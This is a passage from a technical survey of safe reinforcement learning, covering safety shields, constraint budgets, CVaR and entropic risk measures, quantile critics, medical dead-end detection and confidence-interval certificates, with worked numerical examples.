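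This requires knowing the transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, but a designer can leave out the rest. In a Pac-Man game, for instance, the model needs the positions of the player and the ghost but not those of the coins. That model still had more than 100,000 states.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, a media-streaming task and four grid worlds, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and clearly outperformed CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. In the two grid worlds with a lava crossing, it learned much more slowly than an agent without a shield, because it had to find a detour. An agent that stays within a limit of 0.01 can still have about ten accidents in a thousand training episodes.

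### ProSh: a budget with a learned critic

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a learned critic has to replace $\beta$. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) develops this approach for expected cumulative cost. Its method, ProSh, trains a backup policy to minimise cost and a backup critic $Q_b(s,a)$ to estimate the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve after each action. It also trains a separate main policy to maximise reward.

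The main policy proposes a probability for each action $a$ and a budget $y$ for the cost that may follow it. The shield then works as follows, leaving out the discount:

1. It raises any budget that is lower than $Q_b(s,a)$ to that value, so that every action has at least the budget it needs.
2. It computes the average budget over the proposed actions. If this is within the current budget $x$, it changes nothing else.
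3. If the average is too high, it mixes in the backup action with just enough probability to bring the average down to $x$.
4. If $x$ is too small even for the backup action, it takes that action anyway.

In the two-route example with a budget of 0.05, suppose the main policy proposes "short" every time. This needs a budget of 0.1, while "long" needs none, so the shield mixes them equally. Because the shield is differentiable, training can account for how it changes the main policy's proposals and improve the mixture the agent uses.

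After the agent reaches the next state $s'$, its new budget is

$$x' = y - Q_b(s,a) + m(s'),$$

where $m(s')$ is the estimated minimum cost from $s'$, with the discount included. Each possible next state therefore receives the minimum it needs plus the same surplus, $y - Q_b(s,a)$. The agent does not need the transition probabilities for this, because it computes the new budget only for the state it has reached.

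However, the agent can't decide how to divide the surplus. In the example where chance sends it to S or to a safe place, each gets a budget of 0.05. At S the agent can take "short" only half the time, and the budget at the safe place goes unused. The agent earns 1 more reward on average than if it always took "long", which is half the gain the known-dynamics shield allows.

This explains why Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove optimality only for deterministic transitions. In that case, a ProSh policy can achieve at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, if its starting budget is large enough to allow for errors in the critic. The extra budget needed shrinks to zero as the critic becomes exact. For stochastic transitions, they suggest learning a "risk-worthiness" function that would divide the budget among the next states.

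The safety theorem covers stochastic transitions too. Let $\Delta_b$ be the largest error of the backup critic for any state and action. If the starting budget $x_0$ is at least the estimated minimum cost, the expected discounted cost of every shielded policy satisfies

$$C \le x_0 + \frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

(The appendix has $x_0/\gamma_c$ in place of $x_0$, a difference of half a per cent with the discount used in the experiments.)

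The bound holds even if the main policy has learned nothing, so it applies during training. But it is sensitive to critic errors. With $\gamma_c = 0.995$, the second term is $400\Delta_b$, so keeping the excess cost below 1 requires an error below 0.0025 everywhere. If the cost is 1 for each unsafe step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200, so a critic error of 0.5 in a single state makes the bound useless. Measuring this largest error requires knowing the correct values. The theorem therefore shows that the method becomes safe as the critic becomes accurate, but designers cannot use it to calculate a limit on the cost in practice.

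Exploration adds to the cost. If the agent replaces its action with an arbitrary one with probability $\xi$ at each step, the theory adds

$$\frac{\xi\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_c)\big(1-(1-\xi)\gamma_c\big)}$$

to the bound, where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step. With $\xi=0.01$ and $c_{\max}=1$, this is about 134, far above the limits of 5 and 10 in the experiments. ProSh actually adds a little noise to every sampled action, so this part of the theory hardly explains why it was safe in practice.

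The experiments covered six simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with three random seeds each. ProSh stayed within its cost limit throughout training in the two tasks with a speed limit, and after a short initial period in two circling tasks. In the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, its average cost was below the limit, but with the car-like robot the spread across seeds extended above the limit. PPO-Sauté, with its strict cost budget, was safer there but earned almost no reward. CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded the limit on most tasks.

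These results concern the average number of unsafe steps, so they provide little evidence about keeping the probability of any violation low.

### What a shield has to know

RECREG can work with different amounts of knowledge about the transition probabilities. The exact mode requires these probabilities and guarantees safety from the start of training. The model-based mode estimates them from data, calculates the violation probability over a limited number of steps, and gives a statistical guarantee. The model-free mode learns the safety critic directly, and the theory guarantees that learning converges.

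Goodall and Belardinelli also allow rules that depend on the past, such as "do not enter the clean room after the workshop without washing first". A small state machine tracks what the robot has done, and its current state becomes part of the agent's state. Breaking the rule means entering a marked state, so a safety critic can estimate the probability of a violation. The backup policy minimises this probability without discounting.

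In small environments where the agent can store a value for every state, Goodall and Belardinelli report that their results match the theory and that comparable methods did not reliably satisfy the constraints. They also built a version for larger problems on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains on imagined runs. The guarantee for this version requires the learned model to be correctly calibrated.

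All these methods assume that the transition probabilities stay the same. If a robot moves from carpet to ice, a shield that was correct on carpet can allow dangerous actions. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) designed an adaptive shield for hidden changes like this, such as in friction or mass. It infers the current dynamics from recent transitions, predicts how close each action would bring the agent to danger, and adds a safety margin for prediction error. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the size of this margin from past errors. Its usual guarantee requires past errors to be representative of future ones, which is hardest to ensure just after a change the agent has never met. Per-step risks add up here as well, so a margin that holds with high probability at each step can still fail at some point in a long run.

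| Method | What it needs | Guarantee | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield with known dynamics | Transition probabilities relevant to safety | Limit holds during and after training | Probability of any violation |
| ProSh | An accurate backup critic | Limit holds up to an error term | Expected discounted cost |
| RECREG, exact | Transition probabilities | Limit holds from the start of training | Probability of breaking a rule |
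| RECREG, model-based | Enough data to estimate them | Statistical | The same, over a limited number of steps |
| RECREG, model-free | Experience for training the critic | Learning converges | Probability of breaking a rule |
| Adaptive shield | Experience of varied dynamics and representative past errors | Probabilistic, with a margin for prediction error | Predicted danger from the next actions |

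### Dead-ends in medical treatment

In intensive care, an algorithm can't try out treatments to see which ones fail, but it can look for dangerous ones in past records. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a medical dead-end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever the later treatment. They propose a security condition that limits how often a policy may choose each treatment:

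$$\pi(a\mid s) \le 1 - q_{\min}(s,a),$$

where $q_{\min}(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of death that any later course of treatment can achieve after treatment $a$. If this probability is 0.3, the policy may choose the treatment at most 70 per cent of the time. If it is 1, the policy must never choose it. With deterministic transitions, the rule would simply forbid every treatment that leads to a dead-end and allow all others.

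The condition does not keep the overall risk below a chosen level. Suppose one treatment has a minimum death probability of 0.5 and another is safe. The policy may choose the dangerous one half the time, which gives a risk of 0.25 at a single decision. Over ten such decisions, the risk rises to about 0.94. The condition is more useful for warning doctors about particular treatments. Because $q_{\min}$ is the probability of death given the best possible care afterwards, a high value means that the treatment is dangerous however well the patient is treated later.

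Fatemi and colleagues applied this idea to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They grouped treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network summarised each patient's history, a second estimated the risk of death, and a third estimated the chance of recovery. The method raised a warning only when the estimated risk of death was high and the estimated chance of recovery was low. The researchers found likely dead-ends in the records, and the estimates for patients who later died tended to worsen as death approached. Some of these patients had received treatments that the networks estimated to be much riskier than the available alternatives.

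These findings do not show that different treatment would have saved anyone. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a drug can look dangerous because of who receives it. If the records omit something the doctor saw, the networks can't correct for it. Calling a condition a dead-end also implies that no possible treatment would work, but the records contain only the treatments doctors chose. A condition may look hopeless because nobody tried the treatment that would have worked, or because doctors had already stopped active treatment. Only a prospective trial could establish whether acting on the warnings saves lives.

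## Risk measures beyond the expected cost

Two policies can have the same expected cost but very different worst cases. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 10 in every episode, while another incurs a cost of 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. A limit of 25 on the expected cost allows both. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the second policy as its example.

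| Policy | Expected cost | Probability of a cost above 20 | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 one time in ten | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |

The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For an episode cost $C$ and a tail fraction $\alpha$, its formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

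One minimizing value of $\nu$ is the value at risk (VaR), the lowest threshold that the cost exceeds in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. The formula adds to the VaR the average excess over it in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Some researchers instead write $\alpha$ for the confidence level, so their $\alpha = 0.95$ refers to the worst 5 per cent.

If the transitions, the policy and the starting state are all deterministic, every episode has the same cost, so the mean, VaR and CVaR are equal.

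### When the tail adds information

If the only cost is 1 for a violation, which has probability $p$, the CVaR is a function of $p$ alone. When $p$ is below $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ contains every violation and some safe episodes, so its average is $p/\alpha$. When $p$ is at least $\alpha$, it contains only violations:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\{p/\alpha,\,1\}.$$

A limit of 0.25 on the CVaR of the worst fifth is therefore the same as a limit of 0.05 on the violation probability. The CVaR can even lose information. With $\alpha=0.1$, it is 1 at the edge E, where the agent falls one time in ten, and it would still be 1 if the agent fell nine times in ten. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) considers a limit on the VaR, which is a chance constraint and is particularly useful when there is a clear failure,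 such as a collision.

Tail measures add information when violations vary in severity. Suppose two robots each have a 0.1 probability of a collision. The first robot's collisions always cost 10. The second robot's collisions cost 1 with probability 0.9 and 91 with probability 0.1. Both robots have an expected cost of 1 and the same collision probability, so neither an expected-cost constraint nor a chance constraint on collisions distinguishes them. The CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes is 10 for the first robot and 91 for the second. Over the worst 10%, it is 10 for both, so the designer has to choose a tail small enough to isolate the severe collisions.

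A CVaR limit of $d$ guarantees that the cost exceeds $d$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. The reverse does not hold, because a chance constraint does not limit how far the cost can exceed $d$ in those episodes.

### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

The safety critic's Bellman equation applies to entering a marked state, but overspending a budget depends on the costs of the whole episode. Adding the remaining budget $b$ to the state solves this. If a step costs $c$, the next budget is $b' = b-c$, and the probability of overspending satisfies

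$$q(s,b,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[q(s',b',a')\big],$$

with $q=1$ at the end of the episode if $b$ is negative and $q=0$ otherwise. This budget is an amount of cost, unlike the budgets of violation probability that some shields use.

For example, a robot has a budget of 4 and two moves left. Each move costs 1 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. If the first move costs 1, the budget falls to 3, and the last move cannot exceed it. If the first move costs 3, the budget falls to 1, and the last move exceeds it with probability 0.2. The probability of overspending is therefore

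$$0.8\times 0 + 0.2\times 0.2 = 0.04.$$

Suppose the robot can also make the last move slowly, at a cost of exactly 1. To never overspend, it needs to do so only after an expensive first move. A policy that doesn't track the budget would have to make the last move slowly every time to be equally safe. If each move had a fixed cost, the robot could plan both moves in advance without tracking the budget.

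The same recursion gives the CVaR if the final value is the amount overspent instead of 0 or 1. Without the slow option, the robot overspends by 2 with probability 0.04, so its expected overspend is 0.08. The CVaR for the worst tenth of runs is then $4 + 0.08/0.1 = 4.8$. This equals their average cost, because the worst tenth consists of the 4 per cent of runs that cost 6 and another 6 per cent that cost 4. A starting budget of 2 would give 10, and a budget of 6 would give 6, so an algorithm has to search for the starting budget $\nu$ that gives the lowest value.

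Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, credit Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with using this kind of augmented state to turn a CVaR problem into an ordinary Markov decision process. Chow and colleagues use it in actor-critic algorithms with a discount $\gamma$, so a budget $b$ becomes $(b-c)/\gamma$ after a cost $c$. At the end of an episode, the agent incurs a penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$ for each unit over budget, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier and $\alpha$ is the tail fraction.

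The algorithms train the critic, the threshold $\nu$, the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$ together, at successively slower rates. They raise $\nu$ if the cost exceeds it in more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and lower it if the fraction is smaller. They raise $\lambda$ when the estimated CVaR is above its limit. For chance constraints, the designer fixes the budget, so $\nu$ is not learned, and an episode that exceeds the budget receives a final penalty of $\lambda$ regardless of the size of the excess.

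Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability one to a local optimum. They assume finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length, a smooth policy, and at least one policy that stays strictly within the limit. For the CVaR actor-critic, they also assume that the critic's error goes to zero and that states are sampled with discounted frequencies. They acknowledge that the gradient estimates are biased if the agent samples states by following its policy, and they attribute this problem to discounted actor-critic methods in general.

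These methods can also need a lot of data. In the version that learns from complete episodes, only episodes with a cost of at least $\nu$ contribute to the risk part of the policy update. Chow and colleagues sampled 500,000 episodes in one test, a simulated purchasing problem. With a tail of 5 per cent, about 25,000 of them would fall in it.

Jiang and colleagues also add accumulated cost to the state, but they penalise only episodes that exceed the budget, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian penalises every unit of cost. In their deterministic example, the budget is 4, and the agent chooses between a route with reward 8 and cost 5 and a route with reward 3 and cost 3. With an ordinary Lagrangian, the penalty must exceed 2.5 per unit of cost before the agent prefers the second route. If only the first route is penalised, a penalty above 1 per unit of cost is enough.

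Their "CVaR" constraint, $\mathbb{E}[\max(C-d,0)]\le\beta$, limits the expected amount by which an episode's cost $C$ exceeds the budget $d$. CVaR itself is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, and the constraint limits it only indirectly, to at most $d+\beta/\alpha$. They prove that for every positive penalty there is some $\beta$ for which solving the penalised problem also solves the constrained one. A designer who wants a particular $\beta$ therefore has to adjust the penalty until the measured overspend is at most $\beta$.

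### Critics that learn a distribution

An ordinary cost critic estimates one number, the mean. A distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of future cost $Z$, using a Bellman equation between random variables:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} c(s,a) + \gamma\,Z(s',a').$$

The symbol $\overset{D}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. The simplest version learns only the mean $Q$ and the variance $V$ and assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. If the cost of a step depends only on the state and action, the variance satisfies

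$$V(s,a) = \gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',a')\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

The last term measures how much the expected cost varies across the possible next states and actions. It is zero when both the transitions and the policy are deterministic. If the next state is equally likely to be one where the cost is always 0 or one where it is always 100, all of the variance comes from this term.

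This is the approach of Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Qisong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. According to *GIN* (2022), a paper on automated driving, WCSAC's critic approximates the distribution of cost as normal and calculates the CVaR of each action directly. For a normal distribution,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = Q + \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

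where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training then maximises reward minus a weighted CVaR. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had already used a closed-form CVaR for returns. It also made the risk level an input to the policy, so a user could make the agent more or less cautious after training.

The normal approximation can be badly wrong for rare costs. The policy that costs 100 one time in ten has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives an average cost of 62.6 over the worst tenth of outcomes, when the true value is 100. If the cost is instead 1,000 with probability 0.01, the formula gives 275 for the worst hundredth, when the true value is 1,000. For the worst tenth, it gives 185 when the true value is 100. Because the formula can either underestimate or overestimate the risk, a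 designer can't correct it with a fixed safety margin.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) criticizes WCSAC for also updating its Lagrange multiplier from the critic's estimate of risk. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too low and the agent violates the constraint. In the paper's example, the critic's estimate would appear to satisfy a CVaR limit of 70 even though the true CVaR is 100. As Tetteh and Fleming describe it, the 2026 method instead updates its multiplier from the CVaR of cost over complete episodes. Its cost critic learns quantiles, as does the one in a later version of WCSAC.

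A quantile critic makes no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. It learns $N$ numbers $\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_N$, where $\theta_n$ estimates the cost that a fraction $\tau_n = (n-0.5)/N$ of outcomes do not exceed. Each $\theta_n$ moves up by an amount proportional to $\tau_n$ when a sampled target is above it, and down by an amount proportional to $1-\tau_n$ when the target is below it. The CVaR is the average of the highest estimates.

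If a policy costs 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, ten exact quantiles, taken at the 5th, 15th, and so on up to the 95th percentile, are nine zeros and one 100. Their mean, 10, equals the expected cost, and the highest, 100, equals the CVaR of the worst tenth of outcomes. If the probability were 0.04, all ten quantiles would be 0, because the cost is still 0 at the 95th percentile. The estimated CVaR would then be 0, while the true value is 40.

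Bootstrapping can hide much larger risks. Suppose each of ten steps has a 0.01 probability of a violation. At the last step, ten exact quantiles are all 0. At the step before, the targets are 0 with probability 0.99, so the quantiles are also 0, and the same happens at every earlier step. The critic therefore estimates zero risk, although the true violation probability is 0.096. An ordinary safety critic would not have this problem, because it learns the mean.

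Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, uses 16 quantiles, the highest of which is the 97th percentile. To help the critic detect rare costs, it draws a quarter of each training batch from the 10 per cent of stored transitions with the highest costs. If violations fall in that group and safe outcomes do not, this sampling raises the apparent probability of a violation from 0.01 to 0.042, which is enough to affect the highest quantile, but it also raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.325. Unless training corrects for the sampling, the critic's estimates become more cautious, but its CVaR no longer corresponds to the stated risk level.

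*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not train a separate cost network. Its loss combines a quantile loss for the main task with a penalty based on the CVaR of safety costs. The method estimates this CVaR by smoothing a sample of observed costs into a continuous distribution. In simulations of a mobile robot, it reached the goal more often and had fewer collisions than risk-neutral methods.

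The paper also proves that its distributional Bellman operator is a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a single cost distribution. This convergence does not guarantee that the policy meets a CVaR limit. The paper's stated aim is to reduce the CVaR of an episode's total safety cost, but the estimate it describes uses the costs observed at a single time step.

### Risk at each step and over the whole episode

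An algorithm can avoid tracking the budget by applying CVaR at every Bellman backup. But this changes the problem, because applying CVaR step by step generally does not give the CVaR of the whole episode.

Take the ten steps with a failure risk of 0.01 each. Failure costs 1 and ends the episode, and the tail fraction is 0.1. Let $v_n$ be the step-by-step value with $n$ steps left, starting from $v_0=0$. The next step fails with probability 0.01, and the rest of the worst tenth, a share of 0.09, has the value $v_{n-1}$. The backup is therefore

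$$v_n = \frac{0.01\times 1 + 0.09\,v_{n-1}}{0.1} = 0.1 + 0.9\,v_{n-1},$$

which gives $v_n = 1-0.9^n$. In effect, the calculation replaces the failure risk of 0.01 with 0.1 at every step. The whole-episode CVaR instead divides the total probability of failure by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1.

| Steps | Probability of failure | Step-by-step CVaR | Whole-episode CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
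| 10 | 0.096 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.99 | 1 |

The step-by-step value can be lower or higher than the whole-episode CVaR, so a limit on one can't simply replace a limit on the other. For a robot making two moves that each cost 1 or 3, each move costs 3 in its worst tenth of outcomes, so the step-by-step value is 6. The whole-episode CVaR is only 4.8, because both moves cost 3 in just 4 per cent of runs. Over ten moves, the step-by-step value would be 30, a total that occurs in about one in ten million runs.

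With whole-episode CVaR, the drawback is instead that an agent may have reason to abandon its own plan partway through an episode. Suppose an episode starts with a 0.1 probability of an unavoidable cost of 100. If that cost doesn't occur, the agent can earn extra reward by accepting a 0.1 probability of a cost of 50. At the start, the worst tenth of episodes all cost 100, so the gamble leaves the CVaR unchanged and the best plan includes it. Once the agent has avoided the cost of 100, the gamble has a CVaR of 50, and a limit of 20 on the remaining cost would forbid it.

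Step-by-step measures are time-consistent: they do not cause such reversals. Han and colleagues prefer them for this reason, and credit Ruszczyński (2010) with the Bellman equations for a broad class of these measures. Their framework applies two measures at each step, an inner one to random outcomes and an outer one to uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

Suppose that, for a single step, an agent considers violation probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 equally likely. With an inner tail of 0.2, the CVaRs are 0.25 and 0.75, respectively. An outer CVaR over the worse half gives 0.75, whereas averaging the two probabilities first would give a CVaR of only 0.5. Han and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a near-optimal policy in the training environment. Their model has finitely many states and actions, and both risk measures must be coherent, which means, among other things,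 that the risk of two combined costs never exceeds the sum of their separate risks.

### Exponential costs

The entropic risk measure gives large costs extra weight without choosing a tail:

$$\rho_\beta(C) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big], \qquad \beta>0.$$

With $\beta=0.05$, the policy that always costs 10 has a risk of 10, while the one that costs 100 one time in ten has a risk of 55. The first policy's risk is 10 for any $\beta$, but the second's approaches its mean cost of 10 as $\beta$ approaches zero and approaches 100 as $\beta$ grows. For a yes-or-no violation, this measure also depends only on $p$.

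Unlike CVaR, the undiscounted entropic measure gives the same result step by step as over the whole episode. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the expectation $W(s)=\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$ has a multiplicative backup:

$$W(s) = e^{\beta c(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,W(s').$$

Here $P(s'\mid s)$ gives the transition probabilities under the policy. The agent does not need to remember past costs, because they multiply the contribution of every possible future by the same factor. Estimates from samples are noisy because high-cost episodes have so much weight. With $\beta=0.05$, an episode that costs 100 contributes 148 to the average, while an episode with zero cost contributes 1.

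For tasks that never end, $W$ usually grows or shrinks without limit, so researchers study its growth rate. Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, use the equation

$$\Lambda\,Q(s,a) = e^{\beta c(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

$\Lambda$ is the factor by which the best achievable $W$ changes per step in the long run. Multiplying every value of $Q$ by the same number gives another solution, so their algorithm rescales its estimates after every update. They prove that the number of samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, with problem-dependent constants. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for model-free learning in this setting.

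The result assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every state can be reached from every other under any fixed policy. For large problems, the critic has to be a linear function of chosen features rather than a neural network. The method minimises exponential cost but doesn't enforce a separate safety limit.

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, apply the exponential criterion to violations directly. Let $d(s,a)$ be the probability that the next state is safe. Multiplying these probabilities along a run is the same as taking the exponential of a sum of $\log d$, so the probability of staying safe can be written as an exponential criterion. (The expectation is over runs whose transitions are restricted to safe states and rescaled to add up to 1.)

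The agent does not need to know $d$. Leaving out the method's second controller, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[\mathbb{1}[s' \text{ is safe}]\,\frac{\max_{a'}Q(s',a')}{Q_{\text{ref}}} - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the value of one fixed state and action. Dividing by it keeps the values from shrinking to zero, and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ itself converges to the long-run survival factor $\Lambda$. With one safe state and a violation risk of 0.01 per step, $\Lambda$ is 0.99. The probability of surviving ten steps is then $0.99^{10} = 0.904$, which matches the failure probability of 0.096.

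Because $\Lambda$ is a long-run rate, it does not reflect risks that the agent takes only once. If an agent crosses the edge E once and is then safe forever, $\Lambda$ is 1, the same as for an agent that never goes near the edge. Lin and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent can reach every safe state from every other without a violation, whatever policy it follows.

The full method has a regular controller, which minimises task cost, and an emergency controller, which maximises survival assuming the regular controller makes its most dangerous choice. Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's values converge with probability one. If some emergency action prevents a violation whatever the regular controller does, the final policy never leaves the safe states. The guarantee doesn't cover exploration or a policy that has had only limited training.

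In tests on a small grid world and a simplified car task with 169 safe states, the final policies had a violation probability of zero. RCRL and RESPO reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities. However, the emergency controller had a "Shield" action that blocked every unsafe move by design. The tests show that the method learned when to use a perfect shield, which is easier than learning to avoid danger without one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the car task breaks the assumption that every safe state can be reached from every other.

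### Whether training can control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard expected-cost algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. This is partly because the algorithms often failed to keep the mean cost within the budget. The mean was above 25 in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task. The exception was CPO on one task, which had a mean cost of 19 and an average of 139 in the worst tenth of episodes, and earned little reward. A clearer example of a low mean hiding a high-cost tail comes from a task where the robot has to push a box. SAC-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with a learned multiplier, had a mean cost of only 8 on that task, but an average of 76 in the worst tenth of episodes.

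They then tried four kinds of stronger constraint on one of these navigation tasks: a learned estimate of which states are safe, the remaining budget as part of the state, a multiplier driven by the worst recent episodes, and a quantile critic. None brought the cost of the worst tenth of episodes within the budget. Tightening the constraints drove the reward towards zero, while that cost stayed above about 130. Each configuration was trained only once, so any one failure could be bad luck, but all four approaches failed in the same way.

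Results were much better on four tasks where a simulated robot had to move without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC kept the worst tenth within the budget in every run on three tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. The tail measure may not have been responsible, because the method still met the tail limit in every run on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail measure with the mean. In single-run comparisons, ordinary Lagrangian methods with a lower cost target also produced safe policies.

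Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. With OQ-SAC, all the cheetah's episodes were within the budget and earned high rewards. On a task with buttons and hazards, only 7 per cent of episodes were within the budget. They call this an association rather than a cause, because on every speed-limit task at least one method controlled the tail, while no method did so on any navigation task.

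Tetteh and Fleming tested deterministic policies and gave the navigation robots a new layout in each episode, so the worst tenth of these episodes may consist largely of difficult layouts. The variation between episodes may therefore have little to do with stochastic transitions. A robot that can observe the layout could in principle learn a safe route through it. At E, by contrast, the agent cannot predict from any observation which trip will end in a fall.

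## Guarantees when the transition probabilities are unknown

An agent that cannot predict which episodes will violate a constraint may still be able to prove a limit on how often violations happen. The proof requires far more data than it would if every action had only one possible outcome.

### How many trials a proof takes

In a deterministic problem with finitely many states and actions, one trial of each action in each state reveals every transition, so the agent can work out exactly which states are dead ends. Thomas and colleagues remark in a footnote that determinism makes safety "essentially trivial" in such problems. Their method, SMBPO, is meant for continuous states and actions, where the agent can't try every action in every state.

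One safe trial can show that the risk of violating a constraint is zero only if the designer knows that the transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, roughly 3,000 safe trials rule out a risk above 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, but they cannot show that the risk is zero.

The remaining doubt matters most in tasks that never end. Suppose a parked robot has stayed safe for 3,000 steps. A violation probability of 0.001 per step is still plausible, and at that rate the probability of a violation is 0.63 over the next 1,000 steps and approaches 1 in the long run. According to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), no finite sample can exclude a rare transition that has not occurred yet. Guarantees over an infinite horizon are therefore impossible unless the designer knows either which next states are possible or a lower bound on every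 nonzero transition probability. If that lower bound is 0.01, about 300 trips without a fall are enough to rule out falling with 95 per cent confidence.

### The pessimistic backup

A certificate is a computed upper bound on the violation probability that holds with a stated confidence. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the usual way to learn the model behind one. The algorithm counts how often each action led to each next state, turns the counts into estimated probabilities, and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. For every state and action, these intervals define a set $\mathcal{C}(s,a)$ of plausible transition probabilities. The backup then uses the most dangerous member of the set:

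$$\bar q(s) = \max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{C}(s,\pi(s))}\; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bar q(s'),$$

with $\bar q = 1$ at a violation. If every set contains the true probabilities, $\bar q$ is at least the true violation probability in every state, because the true average is always one of the candidates for the maximum.

Suppose the agent has made 100 trips from E and fallen ten times. The estimated risk is 0.1, but a higher true risk could easily have produced the same count. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the true probability within

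$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the estimate, except with probability at most $\alpha$. For $n=100$ and $\alpha=0.05$ this is 0.136, so the certified risk at E is 0.236. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives 0.176. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) prefers it because it is typically tighter. With a limit of 0.2 on the violation probability, the Clopper–Pearson interval allows the short route and Hoeffding's inequality does not, although the data are the same.

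The next table shows the effect of more data if one trip in ten continued to end in a fall. The last two columns use the Clopper–Pearson bound and a limit of 0.05, and assume the designer knows that "long" is safe.

| Falls and trips | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound | Largest share of "short" | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 0.236 | 0.176 | 0.28 | 7.13 |
| 100 in 1,000 | 0.143 | 0.120 | 0.42 | 7.66 |
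| 1,000 in 10,000 | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.47 | 7.89 |
| Probability known | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8 |

Not knowing the transition probabilities therefore lowers the agent's return by up to 0.87 here, and reducing that loss to 0.11 takes a thousand falls. If falls damage a real machine, the designer would probably accept the lower return.

A larger problem has many intervals, and the certificate is valid only if all of them are right. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* divides the permitted error probability equally among all transitions. The intervals widen slowly as the number of transitions grows, because their width depends on that probability only through its logarithm. For ten falls in 100 trips, Hoeffding's upper bound rises from 0.236 with one transition to 0.289 with 32 and 0.396 with a million.

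In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a run-time shield from such sets. Like the earlier shield for known dynamics, it gives the agent a budget of violation probability, but the average next budget must stay within the current one under every transition distribution in the set. They prove that, for these sets, the shield allows exactly the policies that meet the limit in the worst case. The real system therefore meets the limit from the first training episode, with the stated confidence. The method requires data collected beforehand, from earlier runs or a simulator.

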